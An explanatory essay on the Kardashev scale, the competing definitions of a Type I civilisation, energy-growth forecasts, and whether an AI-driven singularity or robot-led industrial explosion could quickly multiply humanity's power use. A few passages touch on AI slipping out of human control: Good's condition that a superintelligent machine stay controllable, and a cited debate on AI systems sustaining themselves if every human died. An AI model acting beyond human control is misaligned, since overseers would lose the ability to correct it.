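# Type I civilisations on the Kardashev scale, and whether a technological singularity would soon produce one

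## The Kardashev scale, the singularity and the claim that links them

The Kardashev scale ranks civilisations by how much power they use. The Soviet radio astronomer Nikolai Kardashev proposed it in 1964, with three levels that most people now associate with the energy of a planet, a star and a galaxy. In that modern sense, humanity would have to use several hundred times more power to reach Type I, the planetary level. A technological singularity is a hypothetical period in which machine intelligence improves itself so fast that earlier trends are no longer a guide to what comes next. Some people who expect a singularity also expect it to move humanity up the scale within years or decades, rather than the centuries that ordinary growth would need. The two ideas have separate origins, and linking them takes several steps of argument.

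### Power, energy and doubling

Energy, measured in joules, is what it takes to heat, move or make something. Power is energy used per unit of time, and one watt is one joule per second. A kettle draws about 2,000 watts, so five minutes of boiling uses about 600,000 joules. Humanity used about 1.77 × 10^13 watts in 2012, or about 18 terawatts, according to the astronomer Ćirković (2016), who reviewed fifty years of work on the scale. A terawatt is a trillion (10^12) watts.

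An order of magnitude is a factor of ten. Writing numbers as powers of ten makes large gaps look small. For example, 10^16 is a thousand times 10^13.

Anything that grows by a fixed percentage each year doubles at regular intervals. The doubling time is 0.693 divided by the continuous growth rate, so a quantity growing at 2.3 per cent a year doubles about every 30 years. Ten doublings multiply a quantity by 1,024, so a thousandfold increase takes about three centuries if each doubling takes 30 years, and about a decade if each takes one year. Much of the dispute over a fast rise to Type I is about which doubling time is believable and how many doublings can happen before something stops them.

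### What Kardashev wanted to know

Kardashev's paper was five pages long and mostly about radio. As the science journalist Meghan Bartels explains in *The Kardashev scale*, he calculated how powerful a signal would have to be for the radio astronomers of his day to detect it across space. A sender who does not know where the listeners are has to broadcast in every direction, so the power spreads over the surface of a growing sphere. At a distance d, a transmitter of power P delivers P/(4πd²) to each square metre of antenna, so doubling the distance cuts the signal to a quarter. Over thousands of light years the losses are enormous, and Kardashev sorted possible civilisations by whether they had enough power to overcome them.

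He gave his figures in ergs per second. They are converted to watts below, alongside the time he calculated humanity would need to reach each level if its power use grew by 1 per cent a year.

| Type | Kardashev's description | Power | Time from 1964 at 1% growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Technology close to the level then attained on Earth | about 4 × 10^12 W | none |
| II | Able to harness the energy its own star radiates | about 4 × 10^26 W | about 3,200 years |
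| III | Possesses energy on the scale of its own galaxy | about 4 × 10^37 W | about 5,800 years |

A Type II civilisation has 10^14 times the power of a Type I civilisation. Because a signal weakens with the square of the distance, the same antenna could pick up a Type II broadcast from ten million times as far away. This explains the roles that Nielsen (2014), in *What Kardashev Really Said*, finds in the original paper, where Type II and III civilisations transmit and Type I civilisations, like ours, listen.

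Kardashev's Type I, in the first row of the table, was roughly the Earth of 1964, which surprises most people who know the scale only from later books. He did not define how "close" to that level a civilisation had to be, but as Nielsen points out, if humanity was a little short of Type I then, it ought to be well past it now. Ćirković's figure for 2012 is more than four times Kardashev's. Under the literal 1964 definition, then, humanity does not need a singularity to reach Type I.

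Kardashev also did not present the types as stages that every civilisation must pass through. Ćirković describes the scale as a practical guide to what a search for extraterrestrial intelligence might find, and the astronomer Valentin Ivanov told Bartels that the classification was "almost an afterthought". The planetary definitions of Type I came later. The astronomer Carl Sagan set Type 1.0 at 10^16 watts, more than five hundred times what humanity used in 2012, and other writers have set the threshold at all the sunlight that strikes the planet. These thresholds fall in the huge gap between Kardashev's first two types, and they are what people mean when they ask whether humanity will become a Type I civilisation.

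Kardashev's dates depended heavily on the growth rate he assumed. Five years later, in a chapter for a Soviet collection published in English as Kaplan's *Extraterrestrial Civilizations* (1971), he tried 4 per cent a year. At that rate, human power use would exceed the sunlight reaching Earth after about 240 years and the whole output of the Sun after about 800, a quarter of the time he had given in 1964. But he concluded that exponential growth is a temporary phase that natural limits will end. When Ćirković writes that any reasonable projection leads "very soon" to Type I, he means soon on astrophysical timescales, where a few centuries are negligible, whereas people who link Type I to a singularity mean a much shorter time.

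### The singularity

The argument behind the singularity is almost as old as the Kardashev scale. The British statistician I. J. Good set it out in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses even the cleverest person in every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design better ones again, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Good called the first ultraintelligent machine "the last invention that man need ever make", provided that it is docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control. Quotations often omit this condition.

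Good's argument implies that machines would keep improving, but it does not establish how fast. Suppose the first redesign takes two years and each later one takes half as long as the one before. The times are then 2, 1, ½, ¼ years and so on, so any number of redesigns would fit within four years. If every redesign takes two years, they arrive at a steady rate, though capability may still grow exponentially. If each improvement is harder to find than the last, and the extra intelligence does not make up for it, the process slows down. Good's premises are compatible with all three cases. Which one holds depends on how quickly useful ideas run out and how much of the work is waiting for experiments and hardware.

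Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, gave the word "singularity" its present use in a 1993 essay. In mathematics, a singularity can be a point where a function is undefined, as 1/x is at zero. Vinge used the word for the point beyond which our models of the future fail, because minds more capable than ours would be shaping events. He expected the technology to create superhuman intelligence to exist within thirty years, and thought this intelligence could come from AI or from other routes, such as computer networks and closer links between people and machines.

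The inventor Ray Kurzweil popularised the idea in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). He describes the singularity as a period of technological change so rapid and deep that it transforms human life irreversibly, and he dated it to 2045 by extending long exponential trends, especially in computing. Good's argument relies on a mechanism that might run fast or slowly, not on extending trends, so it is reasonable to accept one argument and doubt the other.

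None of these definitions includes power use, which the Kardashev scale measures. A program that becomes ten times more intelligent on the same chips draws the same electricity, so it does not move its civilisation up the scale.

### From clever machines to more machines

A second feedback loop, in physical production, would raise a civilisation's position on the Kardashev scale. *The Industrial Explosion* (Davidson and Hadshar, 2025) distinguishes this loop from the intelligence explosion, in which AI systems speed up the making of better AI systems. In an industrial explosion, automated factories and robots build more and better factories and robots. No single robot has to be able to copy itself, as long as the machines, by making parts for one another, can together reproduce the whole set without human labour.

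Davidson and Hadshar expect this second loop to start later because physical work is harder to automate than AI research. Physical work covers a wider range of tasks and involves practical obstacles that software avoids. Data about it are also expensive to collect, whereas office work leaves behind documents and screen recordings.

They also expect it to run more slowly at first, for two reasons. The first is that robot technology is improving more slowly than AI. They estimate that the computing power a dollar buys doubles about every two years, the efficiency of AI algorithms every year or less, and robot technology perhaps every one to four years. Together, the two AI trends amount to a doubling about every eight months, so the difference is not very large if robot technology doubles every year. The second reason seems stronger. A company that has trained a capable AI system can copy it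 at almost no cost and run millions of copies in parallel straight away, but a company with a perfect design for a humanoid robot would still need years to produce millions of them.

The two loops would reinforce each other. More capable AI could design better factories, and the factories could build power stations and chips on which to run more AI. A growing robot economy needs energy and can also build the equipment to capture it, which links the singularity to the Kardashev scale. Davidson and Hadshar call their work a rough research note and say they have limited confidence in its methods and conclusions.

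### The fast view and its steps

Some serious people think the physical world would change very quickly. A prominent example is Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, which evaluates AI systems. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) quotes her as arguing that a vast population of superhuman AI agents would invent technologies radically faster than people could. She thinks that after a year or two they would likely have developed "near-light-speed spacecraft or molecular nanotechnology" (machinery that builds things at the scale of molecules). In an interview with Robert Wiblin, she said there was a "pretty good chance" that the world of 2050 will differ from today's as much as today's differs from that of hunter-gatherers.

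In the quoted passage, Cotra mentions neither energy use nor Type I, so the connection has to be calculated. A one-tonne craft moving at 90 per cent of the speed of light carries about 1.2 × 10^20 joules of kinetic energy. Even with no losses, launching it would take as much energy as humanity used in about eleven weeks of 2012. Launching such craft routinely would require far more power than our civilisation has, but developing one, or launching a few very small ones, would not. The claim that a technology would be invented within two years is therefore weaker than the claim that an energy system hundreds of times larger than today's would be built.

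Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, splits the fast view at much the same place. The first half is that AI systems may get much better very quickly once they do all AI research. Epoch finds this quite plausible and thinks the known bottlenecks do not clearly prevent it. The second half is that enough highly capable AI workers could then build the science-fiction technologies within a couple of years. Epoch finds that almost nobody has worked out how hard the particular technologies are. It could name only one public attempt with explicit assumptions about AI, Damon Binder's study of energy production.

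The disagreement over physical production can be very wide. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra and the journalist Timothy B. Lee debate when AI systems could sustain themselves and multiply if every human died, which would require them to run the mines, factories and power stations. Cotra thinks AI systems will be able to do this soon, while Lee thinks they may never be able to.

Spelled out in full, the claim that a singularity would soon produce a Type I civilisation is a chain of five steps:

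1. AI automates thinking, including the research that improves AI.
2. Thinking machines automate production, including the production of more machines.
3. Automated production multiplies the capture of energy several hundred times over.
4. The planet can bear the result, including the heat into which almost all used energy finally turns.
5. People want that much power and permit others to build the means of supplying it.

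The whole chain is less likely to hold than its individual steps suggest. If, for illustration, each step had an 80 per cent chance of holding, given that the earlier ones had, the whole chain would have a chance of about 33 per cent. The steps must also happen soon, and their delays add up. Even a step that is certain to succeed eventually can take fifty years. There may be ways round some of the difficulties. If the fourth step fails, for instance, energy use might grow in space instead, as Kardashev expected in 1969.

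The evidence also differs from step to step. We already know a good deal from physics about how much heat the Earth can shed, whatever future machines are like. Whether AI can take over its own research is an empirical question, and evidence on it is arriving quickly. The fifth step depends on choices nobody has yet made. Davidson and Hadshar expect strong economic and military incentives for an industrial explosion, but they note that none of its phases is inevitable, since people may decide to stop expanding at some point. That assumes people will still be in control, which was also Good's condition for calling an ultraintelligent machine the last invention humanity need make.

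## How much power makes a Type I civilisation

How much more energy humanity would have to capture to become a Type I civilisation depends on the threshold used. One threshold is all the sunlight that reaches the Earth, about 1.7 × 10^17 watts, which is more than 40,000 times Kardashev's 1964 figure. Sagan's threshold of 10^16 watts lies between the two. People who agree on how much power humanity will use in 2100 could therefore disagree about whether that will make it a Type I civilisation.

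### How the thresholds arose

Kardashev's 1964 paper described Type I in terms of the Earth of that year, and the number he gave matches that description. Because his Types II and III correspond to a star and a galaxy, a planet seems the natural first term, and later writers have often read it into his paper. Jiang and Das (2025), in *From Earthbound to Stars*, write that his Type I harnesses "the total available energy of its home planet". Millis (2011), in *Energy, Incessant Obsolescence, and the First Interstellar Missions*, keeps what he takes to be Kardashev's principle, mastery of a planet's total power, and rejects the 1964 number as a poor match for it. The planetary definition is probably still more useful, because humanity has already crossed the 1964 threshold, which therefore gives no guide to humanity's future.

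Sagan made the lasting change in *The Cosmic Connection* (1973). He replaced the Roman numerals with decimals, so that a civilisation could be Type 0.7 or Type 1.3, and spaced the types evenly, with a factor of ten billion between each and the next. Kardashev's first step had been several hundred times larger than his second. Sagan did not explain why he put Type 1.0 at 10^16 watts. Robert Gray, who searched for alien radio signals, describes the figure as "very roughly the Sun's power falling on the Earth", though the sunlight is 17 times stronger. Sagan also counted only the power that a civilisation could devote to interstellar communication, a restriction that almost everyone has since dropped.

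The full-sunlight threshold is the power of all the sunlight that the Earth intercepts, about 1.74 × 10^17 watts. Above the atmosphere, sunlight delivers about 1,361 watts to each square metre facing the Sun, and the Earth intercepts it as a disc of about 1.28 × 10^14 square metres. Jiang and Das credit the figure of about 10^17 watts to the astronomer Guillermo Lemarchand. In 1994 he described Type I both as close to present-day civilisation, which was Kardashev's meaning, and as having the energy of all the sunlight that falls on the Earth, which is the newer one. The two differ by a factor of more than ten thousand, so the definitions had evidently become confused.

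Writers who base the figure on sunlight do not always get the same number. Millis multiplies the area of the Earth's disc by an average of 164 watts per square metre and gets 2.1 × 10^16 watts, about an eighth of the usual figure. That average looks like the sunlight that reaches the ground, spread over day and night and over the whole globe. If so, it should be multiplied by the area of the whole sphere, which is four times that of the disc, giving about 8 × 10^16 watts.

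A threshold based on sunlight also varies from planet to planet. Jiang and Das took potentially habitable planets from a catalogue, grouped them by type of star, and used the average sunlight in each group, plus or minus one standard deviation, as the range for Type I. The range is 0.7 to 2.1 × 10^17 watts for planets of small red stars and 2.0 to 2.8 × 10^17 watts for planets of stars like the Sun. A good reason not to judge one planet by the average of others is that the Earth receives less than the range for its group, so a civilisation could use all the sunlight that reached the Earth and still fall short of Type I.

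Gray kept Sagan's 10^16 watts for Type I when he extended the scale in 2020. He added a Type 4 at 10^46 watts, roughly the power of all the stars in the observable universe, and a Type 0 at 10^6 watts, or one megawatt. A few blue whales or several thousand people could supply that much power with their muscles. Gray thinks one megawatt is a sensible zero point because a civilisation with so little power could not send signals to other stars.

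### Working out the index

Sagan's even steps make it possible to give any civilisation a score, the Kardashev index K:

K = (log10 P − 6) / 10

Here P is power in watts, and log10 P is the exponent when P is written as a power of ten. For 10^16 watts the exponent is 16, so K is (16 − 6)/10, or 1. Gray describes K as the logarithm of the power in megawatts, divided by ten. The formula is usually named after Sagan, although his book only gives examples that imply it. Wikipedia had the equation by 2004.

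The Energy Institute's *Statistical Review of World Energy* (2026) puts the world's energy supply in 2025 at 600.31 exajoules (6.0031 × 10^20 joules). A year has about 3.15 × 10^7 seconds, so the average power was 1.90 × 10^13 watts, or 19 terawatts. The base-10 logarithm of the power in watts is 13.28, so K is 0.728.

Humanity scores 0.73 but uses only about 0.2 per cent of the power that Sagan's threshold for Type I requires, because the index is logarithmic. A tenfold increase in power adds 0.1 to the index, and a doubling adds 0.03. Gray puts humanity at 0.58 in 1800 and 0.72 in 2015, a rise of 0.14 over the industrial era up to then. Reaching 1 from 0.73 would take a further rise of 0.27.

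| Definition of Type I | Power | K by Sagan's formula | Multiple of 2025 use | Doublings needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kardashev, 1964 | 4 × 10^12 W | 0.66 | 0.2 | none |
| Sagan | 10^16 W | 1.00 | about 525 | 9 |
| Millis | 2.1 × 10^16 W | 1.03 | about 1,100 | 10 |
| All sunlight reaching the Earth | 1.74 × 10^17 W | 1.12 | about 9,100 | 13 |

Today's energy supply averages about 2,300 watts per person, a little more than one kettle uses when boiling continuously. With the same population, Sagan's threshold would mean 1.2 million watts per person, or about 600 kettles, and all the sunlight reaching Earth would be equivalent to more than 10,000 kettles per person.

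The gap between Sagan's threshold and full sunlight is about four doublings. Closing it would take about 120 years if power use doubled every 30 years, but only about four if it doubled every year, as some people expect after a singularity. The choice of threshold therefore affects the date much less if growth is fast. It still matters physically, because a civilisation that captured all the sunlight would leave none for plants. Unqualified, "Type I" is best read as Sagan's 10^16 watts, which is a round number, applies to any planet and is the value the index depends on.

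### Why humanity's score varies

*The Search for Technosignatures* (Vidal, Fields and colleagues, 2026), a review of the signs of technology that astronomers might look for, reports published values of K for modern humanity from 0.55 to 0.76. Because the scale is logarithmic, this range corresponds to a factor of about 125 in power. The amount of fuel the world burns is known far more precisely than that. Vidal and colleagues attribute the spread to slight variations in how authors define K.

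The power needed for Type I depends partly on the formula. Vidal and colleagues use K = 2 + (1/10) log10(P/L), where L is the Sun's output of 3.8 × 10^26 watts, so a civilisation using exactly that much power has a K of 2. Sagan's formula gives the same civilisation 2.06, and its values are 0.06 higher all the way down the scale. Vidal and colleagues put human power use in 2021 at 19.6 terawatts, which gives a K of about 0.67 on their formula and 0.73 on Sagan's. On their formula, K reaches 1 at 3.8 × 10^16 watts, about two doublings above Sagan's threshold of 10^16 watts, and using all the sunlight that reaches Earth gives a K of 1.066.

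K also depends on what counts as energy use. Most statistics count primary energy, the energy in coal, oil or uranium before anyone converts it into something useful. Phil MacDonald of the think tank Ember writes in a foreword to the Energy Institute's review that the world wastes two-thirds of its energy supply as heat. Counting only the useful third would lower K by 0.05, to 0.68.

Setting K = 1 at full sunlight instead of 10^16 watts, while still adding 0.1 for each tenfold increase in power, would lower every score by 0.12. Combined with the switch to useful energy, this would lower humanity's score to about 0.56, close to the bottom of the published range. Reaching the top of the range with Sagan's formula requires about 40 terawatts, twice the official total. Some of the difference could be biomass. The Energy Institute counts only commercially traded fuels and modern renewables, so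 its total excludes firewood that people gather for themselves, while the upper estimate that Vidal and colleagues plot includes the burning of biomass in agriculture.

Ordinary disagreements between statisticians have almost no effect on K. The Energy Institute's total for 2021 works out at 17.8 terawatts, about a tenth below the figure Vidal and colleagues use, but this changes K by only 0.004. A difference of 0.05 or more between two published values of K almost certainly reflects a difference in definition rather than progress or decline.

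### Command of the weather and the oceans

The physicist Michio Kaku defines Type I more loosely. In *Physics of the Future* (2011) he describes a civilisation that has developed all of its planet's energy resources and might therefore change the weather at will, harness hurricanes and build cities on the oceans. Popular accounts often add control of earthquakes and volcanoes. Kaku also sees the spread of global trade, language and culture as early signs of Type I, so his definition involves politics as well as engineering.

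These are abilities rather than amounts of power. The seismic waves from a magnitude 9 earthquake carry about 2 × 10^18 joules, which humanity uses in about 29 hours. We still cannot prevent such an earthquake, because we do not know when a fault will slip and have no means of releasing the strain safely.

Controlling nature may also take little power. Weather is sensitive to small disturbances, so a civilisation with superb forecasts might be able to steer a storm by pushing it slightly at the right moment. A civilisation that used 10^16 watts to smelt metal and run computers would meet Sagan's definition without having any control over where storms go. Great power might help people gain control over nature, but that would need a separate argument, because K measures only power use.

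### What the index leaves out

Power use is a flawed measure even of technological progress, because waste raises the score. According to Carbon Brief's *Six charts show how clean power was world's largest source*, fossil fuels supplied 86 per cent of primary energy in 2025, but their real contribution to the economy was far lower because roughly two-thirds of their energy is wasted during combustion. MacDonald notes that an electric car needs less than a third of the energy of a comparable petrol car. If every machine became that much more efficient and people used them no more than before, everyone would have the same heat, light and travel, but K would fall from 0.73 to about 0.68.

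Accounting rules can have a similar effect without any change in the machines. The Energy Institute counts nuclear power as the heat reactors need, but solar power as the electricity panels deliver. In 2025 nuclear power supplied 8.8 per cent of the world's electricity and solar 8.7 per cent, yet solar counted for only about a third as much as nuclear in the total energy supply. Under this method, a country that replaced its reactors with panels producing the same amount of electricity would rank lower on the Kardashev scale.

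The ambiguity of "using" sunlight matters more near Type I. If it means catching sunlight, a planet tiled with solar panels would meet the full-sunlight threshold. If it means delivering electricity, panels of 20 per cent efficiency would supply at most 3.5 × 10^16 watts, which is enough for Sagan's definition but only a fifth of the full-sunlight threshold. Writers who use the full-sunlight threshold seldom specify which meaning they intend.

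According to the Energy Institute's figures, world energy demand grew six-fold over the past 75 years while the economy grew fourteen-fold. Energy use per unit of output therefore fell by more than half, but the index does not measure this improvement. Gray's calculations provide a more extreme example from radio signalling, the purpose for which Kardashev devised the scale. Broadcasting in all directions takes about 10^15 watts if a 100-metre telescope a thousand light years away is to pick up the signal. Aiming at only one star at a time with a 500-metre antenna reduces the power needed ten-million-fold, to about 10^8 watts, a tenth of the output of a large power station.

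Several writers have proposed other measures to account for what power leaves out. Gray applies the same formula to stored information, setting zero at one megabit, about the content of a book. By a low recent estimate, humanity stores 10^18 bits, which already gives it a score of 1.2. In 1998 the cosmologist John Barrow proposed a scale on which, as Vidal and colleagues describe it, a civilisation advances by controlling smaller and smaller things, from buildings through genes, molecules and atoms to elementary particles and finally the structure of spacetime. Jiang and Das combine energy, information, population and the mass of everything built into a single Civilization Development Index. However, any combined index must weight bits against watts, and physics does not determine that weighting.

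The index also doesn't measure how long a civilisation lasts. One that used 10^16 watts for a century and then collapsed would consume about as much energy in that century as one that stayed at today's level of power use for 50,000 years, but only the first would count as Type I. Duration matters to astronomers because their chance of finding a civilisation depends on how long its traces survive as well as on how bright they are.

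The best defence of the index is that power is measurable. Gray argues that nobody can measure or forecast a civilisation's progress in art or government, whereas energy use can be measured and has trended upwards for centuries. Millis calls energy "the fundamental currency of all physical transactions", and his own calculations support that idea but also show its limits. Carrying 500 people out of the solar system in a 25,000-tonne ship takes at least 2.3 × 10^16 joules, the ship's kinetic energy, and no invention can lower that amount for a ship of that mass and speed. With an advanced rocket the same journey takes 4.8 × 10^18 joules, about 200 times more, so how close a civilisation can get to the minimum depends on its technology.

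Efficiency may also conflict with high power use less than the critics suppose. Vidal and colleagues point out that manipulating very small things can take a lot of energy, as it does in particle accelerators, and that more efficient machines can lead people to use more energy overall. Economists call this second effect a rebound effect, and William Jevons described it in coal use in the nineteenth century. The sixfold growth in energy demand alongside falling energy use per unit of output is compatible with a rebound effect, although other causes, such as population growth, also contributed.

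Counting wasted energy is not a problem when searching the sky for civilisations, because almost all energy, used or wasted, ends up as heat. A planet or a swarm of solar collectors must radiate that heat into space, where a distant telescope might detect it, whereas knowledge and good government produce no such signal.

Measuring progress by power use also makes predictions easier to check. For humanity to use 10^16 watts by 2050, its power use would have to double nine times in 25 years, or about once every two years and nine months, whereas a prediction that it will be "far more advanced" by then could mean almost anything.

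## What the history of energy use predicts

Humanity used 19 terawatts in 2025, up from about 0.6 in 1800 if Gray's score of 0.58 for that year is right. The early figures are reconstructions, because nobody metered energy in 1800, when most of it came from wood, crop waste and charcoal. The long-run series in Our World in Data's *Energy mix* (2026) uses estimates by the energy historian Vaclav Smil for every year before 1965.

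A thirtyfold rise in 225 years is an average of 1.5 per cent a year. Growth was a little over 1 per cent a year up to 1965 and 2.43 per cent from then until 2020, according to *2060* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2022). About 2 per cent is a fair summary of the modern trend, though it is high for recent years. At that rate power use doubles every 35 years, and the nine doublings needed to reach Sagan's threshold would take about 310 years, so Type I would arrive around 2340.

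This is the pace a singularity would have to beat. Reaching Sagan's threshold within 30 years would take growth about ten times as fast.

### Forecast dates

At Kardashev's growth rate of 1 per cent a year, energy use would rise from the 4 terawatts he gave for 1964 to Sagan's threshold in about 2750. That rate has already proved too low, since it implies about 7 terawatts for 2025. Gurovich (2026), in *Kardashev's Conundrum*, points out that Kardashev's paper also mentioned a rate of 3 to 4 per cent for the following sixty years, taken from a 1948 book by Palmer Putnam. Growth at that rate would have brought energy use to between 24 and 44 terawatts by now, so actual use lies between the two projections.

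Millis found that world energy production grew by an average of 1.89 per cent a year from 1980 to 2007, with a standard deviation of 1.73 percentage points. He projected that at the average rate, production would reach his threshold of 2.1 × 10^16 watts in 2390. Adding and subtracting one standard deviation gave him 2209 and 6498. That range is much too wide, because the standard deviation measures how much growth varies between single years. The late date requires growth to average 0.16 per cent, a poor year in his data, for 4,500 years. The uncertainty in the 27-year average is smaller, about a third of a percentage point if the years are independent, and gives dates from about 2334 to 2471. This assumes that the next few centuries will resemble 1980 to 2007.

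Jiang, Feng and colleagues (2022) estimate in *Avoiding the Great Filter* that humanity will reach Type I in 2371. They modelled fossil fuels separately from nuclear and renewable energy and assumed a major change in the world's energy sources, especially in the 2030s. According to Centauri Dreams' *Toward Kardashev Type I* (2022), they consider the date optimistic but achievable. Zhang and colleagues object that the method treats growth in the index K as linear. Linear growth in K means exponential growth in power, here about 1.8 per cent a year.

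Jiang's later paper with Das gives the earliest of the calculated dates, 2271, but that date is doubtful. Jiang and Das ran four simulations, combining two thresholds with two growth rates for nuclear power. With nuclear power growing at 1.57 per cent a year, humanity reached 10^16 watts in 2636 and 2.03 × 10^17 watts in 2271. A civilisation can't pass the higher threshold before the lower one. Jiang and Das attribute the difference to higher average growth in the second case, but the nuclear growth rate is the same in both. Their published equation also includes renewable energy growing at about 4 per cent a year. With the equation's central values, renewable energy alone would pass the lower threshold in about 2256 and the higher in about 2331.

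To avoid extending a single curve, Zhang and colleagues trained a random forest, a machine-learning method that averages the predictions of many decision trees, on economic, population and climate data from 66 countries. GDP was by far the most important predictor. They then applied the model to official projections of GDP, population and climate for 42 major countries and scaled the results up to the world. This gave world energy use of 928 to 940 exajoules in 2060, which is about 30 terawatts, or a K of 0.747. In a scenario where nuclear fusion arrives around 2060 and has the same effect on K as the last industrial revolution, K still reached only 0.772 by 2100. Without such changes, they think reaching Type I could take millennia.

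A random forest can't predict values outside the range in its training data, so it is a poor tool for finding a break in a trend. Zhang and colleagues also took their GDP projections from the OECD, so their forecast omits any explosive economic growth that the OECD didn't project.

Kaku's estimate of one to two centuries is the best known but the least detailed. To reach Sagan's threshold in that time, energy use would have to grow by between 3.1 and 6.3 per cent a year from today. However, Kaku defines Type I more loosely and is not committed to that threshold.

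| Forecast | Growth in power use | Power needed for Type I | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kardashev's 1964 rate | 1% a year | 10^16 W | about 2750 |
| Millis | 1.89% a year (0.16% to 3.62%) | 2.1 × 10^16 W | 2390 (2209 to 6498) |
| Jiang, Feng and colleagues | about 1.8% a year | 10^16 W | 2371 |
| Jiang and Das | about 4% a year for renewables | 2.03 × 10^17 W | 2271 |
| Zhang and colleagues | about 1.3% a year to 2060 | 10^16 W | perhaps millennia away |
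| Kaku | 3% to 6% a year | not fixed | in one to two centuries |

Most of the disagreement comes from the growth rate. The time to Sagan's threshold is the natural logarithm of 525, or 6.26, divided by the growth rate, so it is about 630 years at 1 per cent, 310 at 2 per cent and 210 at 3 per cent. Choosing a slightly different historical period therefore moves the date by a century or more. Zhang and colleagues differ from the others more fundamentally, because they forecast that energy use will grow by a roughly constant amount each year instead of a constant percentage.

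### A curve or a straight line

Gurovich tested exponential and linear growth on world energy data from 1965 to 2024. Power use rose from 4.95 to 20.16 terawatts over that period, by a slightly different accounting from the Energy Institute's. Exponential growth at Kardashev's 1 per cent a year fitted very badly, with squared errors more than a hundred times those of a straight line. The best-fitting exponential grew by 2.01 per cent a year, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.94 to 2.08, but a straight line rising by 0.244 terawatts a year fitted just as well. On a standard score of how well a model would predict new data, the two differed by 5.5, with a standard error of about 18.

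Extended from 2024, the exponential curve reaches Sagan's Type I threshold in about 310 years and the straight line in about 41,000. Sixty years of data can't distinguish the two because power use doubled only twice in that time, and over two doublings an exponential curve still looks much like a straight line.

The latest figures are closer to the line. The International Energy Agency's *Global Energy Review 2026* puts growth in energy demand in 2025 at 8 exajoules, or 1.3 per cent. That adds 0.25 terawatts, almost exactly the slope Gurovich found. The Energy Institute reports growth of 1.7 per cent, or about 0.32 terawatts. Growth of 2 per cent would have added 0.38 terawatts.

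The data rule out only one rate of exponential growth, so Gurovich overstates the result by calling it a "statistical falsification" of exponential growth in energy use. Kardashev chose that rate as a cautious assumption for a calculation spanning thousands of years, and actual growth was faster, which brings Type I closer. Gurovich also argues that exponential growth can't account for years such as 2009 and 2020, when energy use fell, but the rising straight line has no falling years either, and both models allow for scatter around the trend. A better argument against endless exponential growth is that the waste heat would eventually make the planet uninhabitable.

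Gurovich does not rule out a singularity, and accepts that a future technological transition, or expansion beyond the Earth, could restore exponential growth. A curve fitted to the past sixty years could not exclude that possibility.

### Growth has sped up before

The case for expecting a break rests on a much longer history. According to 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*, the economy hardly grew before farming, then grew by perhaps 0.1 per cent a year, and by over 1 per cent a year once the industrial revolution was under way. An observer in 1700 who extended the farming-era trend to the present would have expected the world economy to grow by about 40 per cent, but it has grown more than a hundredfold.

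In 2000, the economist Robin Hanson modelled this history as three successive modes of exponential growth: hunting, farming and industry. Each mode grew about a hundred times faster than the one before and expanded the world economy a few hundredfold before the next took over. Hanson concluded that the pattern weakly suggests a new mode within a century, with a doubling time measured in days. If energy use kept pace with an economy that doubled every fortnight, humanity would cross Sagan's threshold in about four months. The evidence is weak because three modes provide only two transitions to generalise from, and the pattern does not explain how anyone would build power stations that quickly.

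David Roodman, then at the funder Open Philanthropy, fitted a single accelerating curve in 2020 instead of separate modes. The curve is hyperbolic, which means that the percentage growth rate itself rises as the economy gets larger. In the simplest version the rate is proportional to the size of the economy, Y:

dY/dt = aY², which gives Y = 1 / (a(T − t))

Here a is a constant and t is time. Each doubling takes half as long as the last, and Y becomes infinite at the date T. Roodman estimated from the data how strongly growth responds to size, added random shocks, and used estimates of world output back to 10,000 BCE. His median date for the explosion was 2047. He took the result as a sign that the long-run path is unstable, and did not believe that output would become infinite.

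Both exercises depend on figures for ancient economies that are little better than guesses. Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI governance, argued in 2020 that the data before about 1500 are too unreliable to show whether growth accelerated smoothly over a long period or jumped once, around the industrial revolution. If there was only one jump, there is much less reason to think another is due.

Growth in energy use has slowed since about 1970, which is also a problem for the hyperbolic view that growth should keep accelerating. World energy use grew by about 5 per cent a year before the 1973 oil crisis. Millis's average for 1980 to 2007 was under 2 per cent, and the IEA's *Global energy demand growth was met by diverse range of sources* (2026) gives 1.4 per cent for the most recent decade. The doubling time has lengthened from about 14 years to 50. Economic output has similarly grown more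 slowly in recent decades than Roodman's model predicted.

80,000 Hours attributes the end of acceleration to population no longer keeping up with output. For most of history, a larger economy could feed more people, who produced more and had more ideas, which enlarged the economy again. That loop broke in the past century, but robots and AI systems could restore it, because an economy can build more of them as it grows. This argument relies on a mechanism as well as a past pattern, and I find no comparable mechanism in the simple extrapolations.

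Population growth matters even more for energy use. Over the 75 years in which energy demand grew sixfold, the population rose from about 2.5 to 8.2 billion, so energy use per person rose by only about 80 per cent, or 0.8 per cent a year. United Nations demographers expect the population to peak later this century. If energy use per person then kept growing at its old rate, humanity would need nearly 800 years to reach Sagan's threshold. By this estimate, reaching it in the 2300s, the usual date, would require something else to replace population growth as a source of energy demand.

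Over the past 75 years, energy use has grown more slowly than the economy. If that relationship held during an economic explosion, a 525-fold rise in energy use would require an economy about 10,000 times larger than today's. It may not hold for an economy of robots, which could devote a far larger share of its output to heavy industry than people do.

### AI and solar power today

AI has barely affected the world's total energy use so far. Data centres used 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, according to the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*. That averages 55 gigawatts (a gigawatt is a thousandth of a terawatt), or 0.3 per cent of the power humanity uses. A forum post, *The 2026 Statistical Review of World Energy is now out*, quotes a higher estimate of 788 terawatt-hours from the Energy Institute's tables, which would make the share 0.5 per cent. Both figures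 cover all data centres, including those that store photographs and process payments, so AI's share is smaller.

Data centres' electricity demand rose by 17 per cent in 2025. According to Enlit, an energy trade publisher, the IEA put the rise at 50 per cent for data centres that focus on AI. But data centres accounted for only about a tenth of the growth in the world's electricity use. The IEA expects them to consume 950 terawatt-hours in 2030, still little more than half a per cent of all energy use.

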